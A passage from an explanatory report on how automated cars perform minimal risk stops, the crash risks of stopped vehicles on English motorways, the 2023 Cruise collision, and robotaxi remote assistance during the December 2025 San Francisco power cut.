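With these figures, the car should drive on. In general, if the refuge is *D* kilometres away and the wait is *T* minutes, driving on is safer when 50*D* is less than 9.5*T*. Stopping in the lane becomes safer if the refuge is more than 3.8 km away, if the failed sensor makes driving nearly five times as dangerous as assumed, or if the wait is shorter than about four minutes. A sleeping driver might wake and drive off within that time, but the car cannot rely on this.

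The result changes if the car is in the middle lane and the failed sensor covers its blind spot. Suppose there is a 2% chance that another vehicle is there, and that one in ten of those cases ends in a serious crash. The lane change alone would then cause 2,000 serious crashes per million, ten times the total for stopping in the lane. Changing lanes would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than 150 serious crashes per million, or about one in 6,700. Which sensor has failed can therefore matter much more than the distance to the refuge.

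The example also treats every serious crash as equally bad. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent in which the car assigns each bad event a magnitude as well as a probability. In the patent, a car waiting behind a large truck at an intersection has to decide whether moving to the next lane for a better view is worth the small risk of hitting a vehicle it has failed to detect. If a crash into the stationary car counted twice as much as a crash at 60 km/h, the break-even wait in the motorway example would fall to about two minutes.

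Real figures for this arithmetic would be hard to obtain. The risk of driving with a damaged sensor depends on things the car can no longer see well, so the damage also makes the car's own estimate of that risk less reliable. A maker could instead test each type of sensor loss beforehand and store a maximum speed and distance for it. The car would still need to identify the fault correctly, but it wouldn't have to calculate the crash risk itself.

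### How often must pulling over succeed?

A car can try to reach the refuge without being certain it will get there. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wants it to remain able to make a controlled stop at every point along the way. If the attempt fails, the car stops in its lane, as it would have done without trying. If we use the invented figures for the car already in the edge lane, and assume every attempt carries the full risk of the 800-metre drive, trying is safer as long as it succeeds at least 21% of the time.

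That favours an early attempt, but only if the car keeps checking that it can still stop. The car is worse off if it uses up its reserve power on the way, or crosses a lane and finds the refuge occupied. In 2019 the consortium called for criteria on when a car should give up parking and stop in its path. ISO now provides for switching between types of manoeuvre.

Other drivers also affect whether the attempt succeeds. *Experimental Study of Safety of a Lane Change* (Kojima and Iwase, 2022) used a driving simulator in which a participant drove behind an automated car on a motorway as it began a minimal risk manoeuvre and moved from the second lane into the first. The researchers varied the lane change and the braking to identify what makes the move safer. Such tests are needed because a path that is collision-free in the planner's model may still startle a driver who did not expect a slowing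 car to pull in ahead.

In towns, an autonomous vehicle usually pulls over to the kerb. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes the typical fallback as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. It criticises the assumption that less movement means less risk, because a stationary car is safe only if the people around it can adapt. A robotaxi at the kerb may still block a bus or a fire engine, even if it is out of the way of cars.

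A robotaxi also has nobody at the wheel to move it if it stops in a bad place. If the road is blocked, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium expects it to stop in its path until the obstruction clears or the fleet operator deals with it. A passenger may be able to press an emergency stop button, for example because of a fire in the cabin. The consortium does not count the resulting stop as a minimal risk condition, because the passenger chose the moment and the car may have had no chance to look for a suitable place.

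The consortium says that once the car has stopped, it must stay in place without relying on electrical power. A parking brake that locks mechanically would do this, but brakes that need continuous pressure might release as the reserve runs down. This matters most on a slope, where a car that stopped correctly could roll back into traffic several minutes later.

A success rate for the whole manoeuvre would be useful to buyers and regulators, but a single percentage could mislead them. A car might reach the shoulder on 99% of attempts when the driver is asleep and everything works, but on only half of them after losing a side sensor. Testers would have to report a separate rate for each type of fault. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that a car fails less than once in 100 attempts, they would need about 300 attempts without a failure. Six types of fault would require about 1,800 attempts,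 which is practical in simulation and on a test track but not on a public motorway.

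## How dangerous is a car that has stopped itself?

A car that has stopped with its hazard lights on may have done all the rules require, but another vehicle can still hit it. On England's main roads, collisions with stopped vehicles are uncommon, but they kill or seriously injure more people per collision than other collisions do. The danger depends mainly on where the car stops, how fast the traffic behind is moving, how far ahead drivers can see and how long the car stays there.

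### Least risk and acceptable risk

A minimal risk condition can still be too dangerous to accept. Kröger and Brettin therefore compare the stopped car's risk with a threshold of accepted risk, although they don't give a value for the threshold. They note that people don't usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, but even there the risk may exceed the threshold, or rise as the traffic changes.

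They suggest that a car should probably not drive itself on a stretch of road where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position that nobody could resolve. A long bridge without a shoulder might be an example. The system may be able to cross it easily, but a car that failed halfway could stop only in a lane, so an eyes-off car would have to hand over to its driver before the bridge.

UN guidance is less specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text under which the rules determine when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The drafters expect the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights, but a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could also meet that description.

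### The stop a car can make and the stop it should make

In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the automated system. He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars.

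| What happens | Best stop the car can make | Stop it should make |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder |

After the deer strike, the road and the rest of the vehicle would still allow a stop on the shoulder, so Smith insists that the automated system has failed. He does not necessarily blame the maker, because safety engineering assumes that some parts will fail. A human driver blinded in the same collision might stop in the same place, but engineers can give a car spare sensors.

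Without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop the car can make, a car that can only stop in its own lane always achieves one and would count as Level 4. A maker could also lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply. Smith's expected condition prevents this by requiring a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

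He admits it is hard to say where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The distinction still helps in judging the car with the sleeping driver. If that car stops in its lane beside an empty, reachable shoulder, it has not reached the expected condition. But even a car that meets Smith's standard may be in danger, like the one stopped in the blizzard.

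### How often, where and for how long

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for a hierarchy of stopped states, because a car can lose its abilities in many ways. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often the car performs the manoeuvre, how risky its position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. Leaving aside the risk of the manoeuvre itself, this gives a simple product:

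risk per hour of driving = stops per hour × risk per minute while stopped × minutes stopped

In the invented figures used earlier for the refuge 800 metres away, a minute in the lane was 20 times as dangerous as a minute in the refuge. Suppose one system stops in a refuge once every 1,000 hours, another stops in a lane once every 100,000 hours, and both wait equally long for help. The first system would cause five times as much harm despite stopping in a safer place, because it would stop 100 times as often.

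How long a stopped car waits for help depends partly on the road operator. England's traffic officers took an average of 9 minutes and 49 seconds to reach emergencies, down from 17 minutes, according to *National Highways publish Smart Motorways Stocktake* from CIHT, a British professional body for transport. That would remove about 40% of the risk before help arrives if every minute were equally dangerous, but the reduction is probably smaller because the first minutes, before anyone has warned other drivers, are likely to be the most dangerous.

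### What English crash records show

England is a useful place to study stopped vehicles because some of its motorways have a permanent hard shoulder and others have only emergency areas at intervals. The table gives rates per hundred million vehicle miles for 2020 to 2024, from the *Road Safety Performance Overview 2024* by National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads.

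| Type of road | Injury collisions with stopped vehicles | People killed or seriously injured in them | People killed or seriously injured in all other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional motorway with a hard shoulder | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| Motorway with a hard shoulder and variable speed limits | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| Motorway with a part-time hard shoulder | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Motorway without a hard shoulder | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
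| Dual-carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.24 | 2.48 |

Motorways without a hard shoulder had about 30% more collisions with stopped vehicles than motorways with one, and National Highways found strong evidence that the difference was not due to chance. But the roads without one had a lower overall rate of deaths and serious injuries (1.22 against 1.35), because collisions between moving vehicles are far more common. The lower overall rate is a reasonable defence of these roads as a whole, but it is less relevant to a car that has to stop on one.

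Collisions with stopped vehicles made up 4.1% of injury collisions on the whole network but 7.2% of deaths and serious injuries. Per collision, they killed or seriously injured about 1.8 times as many people as other injury collisions.

The hard shoulder is dangerous too. Over the same five years, 23 people died in collisions involving a vehicle entering, leaving or standing on one, which is one in 17 deaths on these motorways. Nobody died in an emergency area on the motorways with a part-time hard shoulder or no hard shoulder. This suggests that emergency areas are safer, but the comparison does not account for how many vehicles stopped in each place.

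These rates are per mile driven, but a maker needs to know the risk per stop. We can estimate this roughly for motorways without a hard shoulder. Radar there was detecting about 1,900 stopped vehicles a month, according to an earlier progress report, National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake*. At 2024 traffic levels, the 2023 collision rate implies 25 injury collisions a year and the 2024 rate implies 14. That is one for every 900 to 1,600 detected stops.

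The same method gives one person killed or seriously injured for every 1,500 to 2,800 stops, depending on whether the casualty rate is the five-year average or the 2024 figure. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the radar also covers emergency areas, misses some vehicles and raises false alarms. The invented rate used earlier, one serious crash per 5,000 stops of 20 minutes in a lane, probably did not overstate the danger.

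The rate of stopped-vehicle collisions on these motorways fell from 0.29 in 2018–2022 to 0.12 in 2024, after National Highways installed the radar, but the company warns that the numbers are too small to draw conclusions yet. National Highways also had to switch much of the radar off temporarily while it built 151 more emergency areas, according to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). Highways Magazine quoted the president of the AA, a British motoring organisation, as saying that a third of the radar schemes tested had failed to meet the standard.

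### From breakdowns to automated stops

An automated car that stops itself has some advantages over a human-driven car that breaks down. It can report its position as soon as it begins to stop, without waiting for radar to detect it. If its driver is merely asleep, it can also choose where to stop, whereas a car with a seized engine may have little choice.

Other differences increase the danger. A driver whose engine is failing is awake, can often coast to the side and can then leave the car, while the sleeping driver stays inside. A car that hits the stopped one at 130 km/h, the speed of traffic on some motorways, has about a third more kinetic energy than one travelling at the English limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). Other countries may also lack England's radar and its overhead signals for closing a lane.

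The most important difference from a mechanical breakdown is probably the weather. Most mechanical breakdowns have little to do with visibility, but fog or heavy snow can take an automated car out of its operational design domain. If nobody takes over, the car may then stop when other drivers are least able to see it. English breakdown data would understate the danger of each of these stops, even if they were very rare.

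The English figures seem a reasonable starting point for stops caused by a sleeping driver in clear weather. For stops caused by weather, a manufacturer would need separate evidence, or a system that hands control to the driver well before fog becomes thick.

### The driver behind

A driver approaching a stationary car needs enough distance to react and then brake. At a speed of *v* metres per second, a reaction time of *t* seconds and braking of *a* m/s², that distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 130 km/h, an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 253 metres.

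The next table shows how fast each driver would hit the stopped car if they first noticed it at various distances and did not steer around it.

| Distance at which the driver notices the car | Alert driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 99 km/h | 126 km/h |
| 150 m | 45 km/h | 103 km/h |
| 200 m | Stops in time | 74 km/h |
| 250 m | Stops in time | 18 km/h |

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the alert driver could stop in time from up to 96 km/h, and the driver who reacts more slowly from up to 72 km/h. Anyone driving faster is relying on the lane ahead being clear.

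Curves also shorten the view. On a bend with a radius of *R* metres, a driver whose path runs *m* metres from a wall on the inside can see about √(8*Rm*) metres ahead. If the radius is 1 km and the wall is 2.5 metres away, that is 141 metres, too little even for the alert driver. To give the slower driver 253 metres, the wall would have to be 8 metres away. A car that can choose where to stop should therefore avoid the inside lane of a bend and the road just beyond the bend.

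At night, drivers can see hazard lights from much further away, but they may not immediately realise that the car is stationary. They judge their closing speed partly by how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in their view. If they notice this growth only once it reaches about 0.003 radians per second, a commonly used threshold, a driver at 130 km/h will not notice a stationary car 1.8 metres wide growing until it is about 147 metres away. Flashing hazard lights help because drivers suspect a problem sooner. If a power failure has put the lights out and dipped headlights reveal the car at 60 metres, even an alert driver travelling at 130 km/h will hit it at about 126 km/h.

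Traffic can also hide the stopped car. Suppose the vehicle in front swerves around it from 50 metres away. An alert driver following two seconds behind then has 122 metres to stop in, and would hit the stopped car at about 80 km/h. The BMW employees who took over in Gold's simulator faced much the same situation.

Most drivers avoid the collision by changing lanes or by looking further ahead. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, 167 of them have to avoid the stopped car in ten minutes. With one injury collision per 900 to 1,600 such stops, only one driver in roughly 150,000 to 270,000 would fail badly enough to injure someone. The danger comes from the number of drivers who have to avoid the car, which is why closing the lane quickly is useful.

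### Passengers who get out and emergency vehicles that cannot pass

When a car has stopped in a live lane, the people inside have to decide whether to stay in it. The AA advises those who cannot get out safely through the passenger side to keep their seat belts on, switch on the hazard lights and other lights, and call the emergency services. A driver who has just woken up may not think of any of this and may open their door into passing traffic.

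In *What Just Happened?*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) used a driving simulator to explore how people respond to such stops. They point out that the manoeuvre may completely surprise someone who was busy with something else, which makes that person's behaviour unpredictable. The car could help by briefly announcing why it has stopped, whether help is coming and which door to use.

The car could also control the doors. Kröger and Brettin mention "smart" door locking as one improvement that came out of their analysis of what could happen after a stop. A lock that opened only the doors away from traffic would prevent people from getting out on the traffic side, but locking every door could trap them in a fire. A warning that the occupant can override seems safer, especially when the sensors that watch the traffic may have failed.

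A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it by delaying emergency vehicles. In a queue, human drivers can edge aside to let an ambulance through, but a car with nobody awake at the wheel stays where it is. Stopping on the hard shoulder only partly solves this, since emergency vehicles may need that too. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis had got in the way of its crews. Crash statistics do not include this harm, because the person who suffers from the delay may be several streets away.

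### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a car injured a pedestrian by moving after it had stopped. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. According to the suspension order the California Department of Motor Vehicles issued later that month, it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h) with her still beneath it.

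Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. Their findings, published in January 2024, were that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the system did not recognise that a person was trapped. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

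Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that decided what to do after a collision. The company estimated in its recall notice that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An event that rare might never appear in testing on public roads.

Pulling over was an improvement by the usual ranking of stopping places, since a car at the kerb obstructs less traffic than one in a lane. That ranking assumes that the only danger in moving the car is hitting something on the way. After a collision with a person, a low-speed vehicle should stay still until someone has checked underneath and around it. The choice is harder on a motorway, where staying in the lane exposes everyone there to fast traffic, but a car that cannot identify what it has hit still has no good basis for deciding that it is safe to move.

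### Where to build refuges

Better roads could make some of these choices easier. In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues adapt a BSI ranking of stopping places by risk. Designated parking areas are the least risky, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. The riskiest is a stop that completely blocks the traffic lane. They propose two kinds of refuge.

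An emergency refuge lane lies on the far side of the hard shoulder. It leaves the shoulder free and has room for several cars. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, typically on unused land at a junction. It holds more cars and keeps them further from traffic, but a damaged car may be unable to reach it.

To work out how much room a refuge lane needs, García and colleagues had three drivers pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, ten times at each speed. They recorded the gap each driver left and the car's position across the 2.7-metre lane. An automated car with a failed sensor might need more space than these human drivers did in undamaged cars.

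The distance between refuges affects how many cars can reach one. If a fault is equally likely anywhere along the road and refuges are one mile (1.6 km) apart, a car that can travel another kilometre has a 62% chance of reaching one. If refuges were half a mile apart, the car would always reach one, though it might not find a free space. Closer spacing therefore helps most when the car can't go much further.

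England has been adding roadside refuges, called emergency areas, for human drivers. National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2025) reports that a new stretch of the M6 opened in December 2024 with 22 emergency areas instead of the 10 originally planned. Automated cars could use them too, if their maps include the locations and the maker has tested driving into them. A car that can only brake in its lane cannot reach an emergency area, so building more of them cannot replace backup steering and sensors.

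### Slow stops in towns

Defenders of automated driving can reasonably object that a motorway is the worst place to stop. In towns, cars often stop in the street to park, deliver goods or let people out. Kröger and Brettin agree that stopping there is generally less dangerous, because the difference in speed is smaller and other road users are more used to stationary vehicles.

Most urban stops are probably far less dangerous for the people inside the stopped car, because traffic is slower. At 50 km/h, the alert driver needs 37 metres to stop and the one who reacts more slowly needs 59, compared with 163 and 253 at 130 km/h. A car that hits the stopped one without braking at 50 km/h has only about 15% of the kinetic energy it would have at 130 km/h. The remaining risks fall more on others, such as a cyclist who has to swerve around the car or a patient waiting for an ambulance.

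The objection is weaker for motorway systems that work only in traffic jams. Such a car may stop because the jam has cleared, just as the traffic behind it is speeding up. If the driver is asleep, a car that began its stop at walking pace can still be stationary in its lane a few minutes later, when other vehicles there are travelling at 130 km/h.

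## What can remote staff do, and what happens when they cannot?

A car that has stopped in its lane with a sleeping driver needs somebody to move it. Robotaxis also get stuck, and they have no driver, so their operators employ people in control rooms to help. These staff mostly answer the cars' requests for guidance and rarely drive them. They can easily help one car at a time, but on one evening in December 2025, hundreds of cars in San Francisco needed help, and many stood at junctions until staff replied.

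### One call from a driverless car

Much of the public detail about this work comes from letters that seven American operators sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026) runs driverless lorries, and the other six, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, work on driverless cars.

Suppose a robotaxi finds its lane blocked in a busy pick-up area. In Motional's description, the call runs roughly like this:

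1. The car recognises that the situation is unusual, comes to a controlled stop and contacts the control centre.
2. It sends information about the scene and a proposed plan. A remote worker can also see through its outside cameras.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, and does not move if something is in the way.
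5. The car drives on. If the worker cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the worker then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Nobody watches a particular car for its whole trip. In one example that Waymo gave the senator, a worker suggests a path, but the car has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. The car waits until the road is clear, backs up to make room, and follows another suggestion to rejoin the road.

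Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed without a reply. According to the company, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people. The number of replies that changed what a car did would be a better measure, but Waymo treats that as confidential too.

The car can check a remote worker's advice against its sensors, which can detect a cyclist in a suggested path whatever the worker says. But when the car requests help because it cannot interpret something, it has little of its own to compare with the reply. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop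 sign extended.

### Why delay matters more in remote driving

Latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker, is a small part of the wait for help. Waymo puts the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the worker's time to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds". The car is either stationary or driving itself meanwhile, so another tenth of a second makes little difference.

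In remote driving, the worker sees the road after a delay, and their steering or braking reaches the car after another. The table assumes total delays of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, twice Waymo's one-way figures, although Waymo does not use remote driving. The last column shows how far a car travels if the link fails and the car brakes itself to a stop at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 s | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Braking distance if the link fails |
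|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 24 m |
| 130 km/h | 11 m | 18 m | 163 m |

The remote driver's reaction time adds to these delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive the car directly. They may do this as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla presents this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The limit seems sensible, because a car that loses its connection at 10 mph needs only a few metres to stop. However, it also prevents remote staff from driving a car through fast motorway traffic.

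Waymo has built a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

If the connection drops during remote assistance, the automated system is still driving. The companies say that Motional's cars then make a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If the connection drops during remote driving, the car has no driver, so an automated system has to take over at once. This is the reverse of a handover in an eyes-off car, where the human takes over from the system.

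### How many cars one person looks after

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles (550 km) for each hour a worker was on duty. About half of the workers were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include the senior American team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

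The other companies published much less. The table combines their letters with answers that Markey's office obtained afterwards.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
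| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

All seven declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on its rate. If each request took 30 seconds to answer and the staff never paused, each person could answer 120 an hour, and the staff together could answer one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate must be well below that, but the figures are compatible with one request every ten miles or one every thousand.

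Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Its cars have evidently learned to get around many of these obstacles by themselves, but the percentages don't show whether they need remote help less often overall, because other kinds of call may have become more common.

### The San Francisco power cut

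On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

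Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the slow replies left some cars stopped at junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

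Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as lasting two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA, the city's transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they seem to have counted stoppages as cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average.

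SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Firefighters can ask Waymo to have a remote worker move a car, but this only works if someone answers the phone. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

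People had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person by SFCTA's count, or 62 by Waymo's. If each retrieval followed a separate stoppage, about 96% of the stoppages ended without a retrieval. Most of the cars were therefore stuck because remote staff answered late, rather than because the situation was impossible to resolve remotely.

Waymo kept the service running at first because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility expected power to return sooner than it did. The company eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has changed how it staffs major incidents. At the hearing, its representatives would not say how many people it had added.

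Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if communication fails, but during the power cut a car with a working connection could stand at a junction for minutes because the remote worker was busy. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if a remote worker does not respond "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the motorway. Aurora's rule is better, because a stationary car blocks the traffic behind it whether the connection has failed or the worker is busy.

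Waymo's disruptions continued after the power cut. KQED later reported that the mayor had written a letter amid growing scrutiny of the disruptions. It also reported that Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called the March hearing, had submitted a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

### What happens when everyone calls at once

A remote staff that is more than adequate on an ordinary day can fail during a power cut. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, or 40 cars per worker, which is close to Waymo's average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The workers can then answer 40 calls a minute.

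On an ordinary day, each car calls the remote staff once an hour, which keeps about seven of the 20 workers busy on average. If the cars call independently, all 20 workers are busy for only about one call in 40,000.

During a power cut, each car has to call after every ten minutes of driving. If staff answered every call at once, the fleet would make 76 calls a minute, nearly twice what the staff can handle, so cars start to wait. A waiting car makes no further calls. The queue stops growing when 400 cars are standing in the street and 400 are still driving, because those still driving make 40 calls a minute, which the staff can handle.

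| Situation (invented figures) | Staff | Average wait for a worker | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | Practically none | 7 |
| Power cut | 20 | 9.5 minutes | 400 |
| Power cut, more staff | 30 | 2.8 minutes | 200 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 40 | 6 seconds | 45 |
| Power cut, half as many calls per car | 20 | 20 seconds | 32 |

The short waits in the last two rows allow for random variation in driving and answering times. In the table, the wait rises very steeply when the staff can't keep up with the calls. Halving the calls helps about as much as doubling the staff, which supports Waymo's decision to change its software. But that change deals with dark traffic signals, and an earthquake or an evacuation would raise different questions in many cars at once.

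An operator can also reduce the number of cars. With 400 on the road instead of 800, the fleet would make 38 calls a minute, just within the capacity of 20 workers. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers calls to another centre. Reducing the number of cars only works if it is done early, because a car already waiting at a junction cannot easily leave the road.

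Real standstills are probably worse than the example, because stationary cars get in each other's way. Stanford CIS published a comment on pictures from the power cut that showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if both the cars and the remote staff treat each vehicle as independent. A worker who answers calls in order of arrival may tell a car at the back to proceed while the cars ahead still block it.

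### Help only where the car can stop without it

Losing remote help is more dangerous for a robotaxi at roadworks outside its operational design domain than at a dark junction, which its maker planned for. At the roadworks, the car may have no system on board that can stop it properly. To avoid this, Brettin and colleagues propose that remote staff should help a car only where it could still make a minimal risk manoeuvre without them. They apply this condition to remote assistance as well as remote driving.

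Operators have mostly dealt with unreliable connections by choosing areas with good coverage or slowing down where the signal is weak. Brettin and colleagues think this helps but don't think it is enough to establish that the car is safe. A company can fit a second modem, but it doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. If the car can always stop itself, losing the connection inconveniences passengers but doesn't endanger them.

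In this scheme, the automated system drives within its own domain. Remote staff may help in a wider domain beyond it, because a dedicated onboard system can still bring the car to an adequate stop there. Outside both domains, remote help carries an unreasonable risk, even with an excellent connection. If the car detects that it is nearing the outer edge and no handover back to the automated system is planned, it stops while it still can. The scheme offers little protection if the car crosses the edge without detecting it.

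Simple braking does not satisfy the condition. In the group's simulation of straight-line stops, the vehicle behind was likely to hit the car even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. Other researchers instead propose keeping a corridor ahead of the car free so that it always has room to brake, which protects whatever is in front but does not prevent a collision from behind.

The stopping system must work in the same conditions that the automated driving system could not handle, and Brettin and colleagues accept that remote staff therefore cannot extend a car's domain without limit. Stopping is still a narrower task than driving through. Among the cones, the stopping system must detect workers and barriers and find a few metres of clear road, but it does not have to interpret hand signals or identify which lane markings are temporary.

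The proposal is a design principle with a worked example, so it offers no evidence about how often such a system would succeed. The researchers also find it unclear how existing companies handle these cases. Motional says its remote interactions typically happen when the car is stationary or moving very slowly, which makes a safe stop much easier.

### Leaving the stopped state

Once a car has stopped itself, somebody has to decide what happens next. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards provide little guidance on this, although EU rules require a fully automated car to stay put until a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone. In their paper, which concerns private cars, a remote operator has three basic options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place.

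To choose well, the operator needs to know why the car stopped. The researchers selected five of their nearly 30 causes and drew a "scenario tree" for each, in two sessions with up to eight participants. A tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. The trees contain no probabilities, so they show what could happen but not how often.

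In most cases, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. But in some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or its own design limits. This raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches also ended with the car returning temporarily to the road, sometimes with a partly defective automated system, because that was less risky than leaving it where it had stopped.

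The hardest case is a car that has stopped in a motorway lane because of a fault. Leaving it there is dangerous, but Kröger and Brettin describe several ways moving it could make matters worse. The connection might fail halfway, the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to set off. The operator may therefore have to choose between two unacceptable options, which the researchers say could create legal problems.

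Taking time to decide is also dangerous. In the earlier example of a refuge 800 metres away, which used invented figures, standing in the lane for five minutes carried the same risk as driving a kilometre with the failed sensor. An operator in the middle of a quiet shift must understand the traffic, the fault and the people in the car within those minutes, using data that may come from the damaged car. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, at least until operators have more experience.

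They find it paradoxical to bring in a person to make up for the limits of a system meant to remove human error. A car that could check its own condition and work out how to leave would need less help. They think people outside the car are indispensable for now, both remotely and on the road.

### Could remote staff rescue a private eyes-off car?

At 130 km/h, remote staff could do very little for the sleeping driver before the car stops. The car reaches the cones 5.5 seconds after detecting them. A remote worker who answered in three seconds would have 2.5 seconds left, less than an alert driver typically needs just to touch the controls. In Gothenburg, drivers sitting in the car needed about 15 seconds to return to normal attention. A remote worker has no obvious advantage over them and would also have to cope with the delay.

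A limit marked on the map leaves more time. If the car issues a takeover request a minute before it reaches the limit and the driver does not respond, a remote worker could check the traffic and approve a stop in the next emergency area. But the car still has to drive there by itself, and the manufacturer could store the emergency area's location in the car without employing remote staff.

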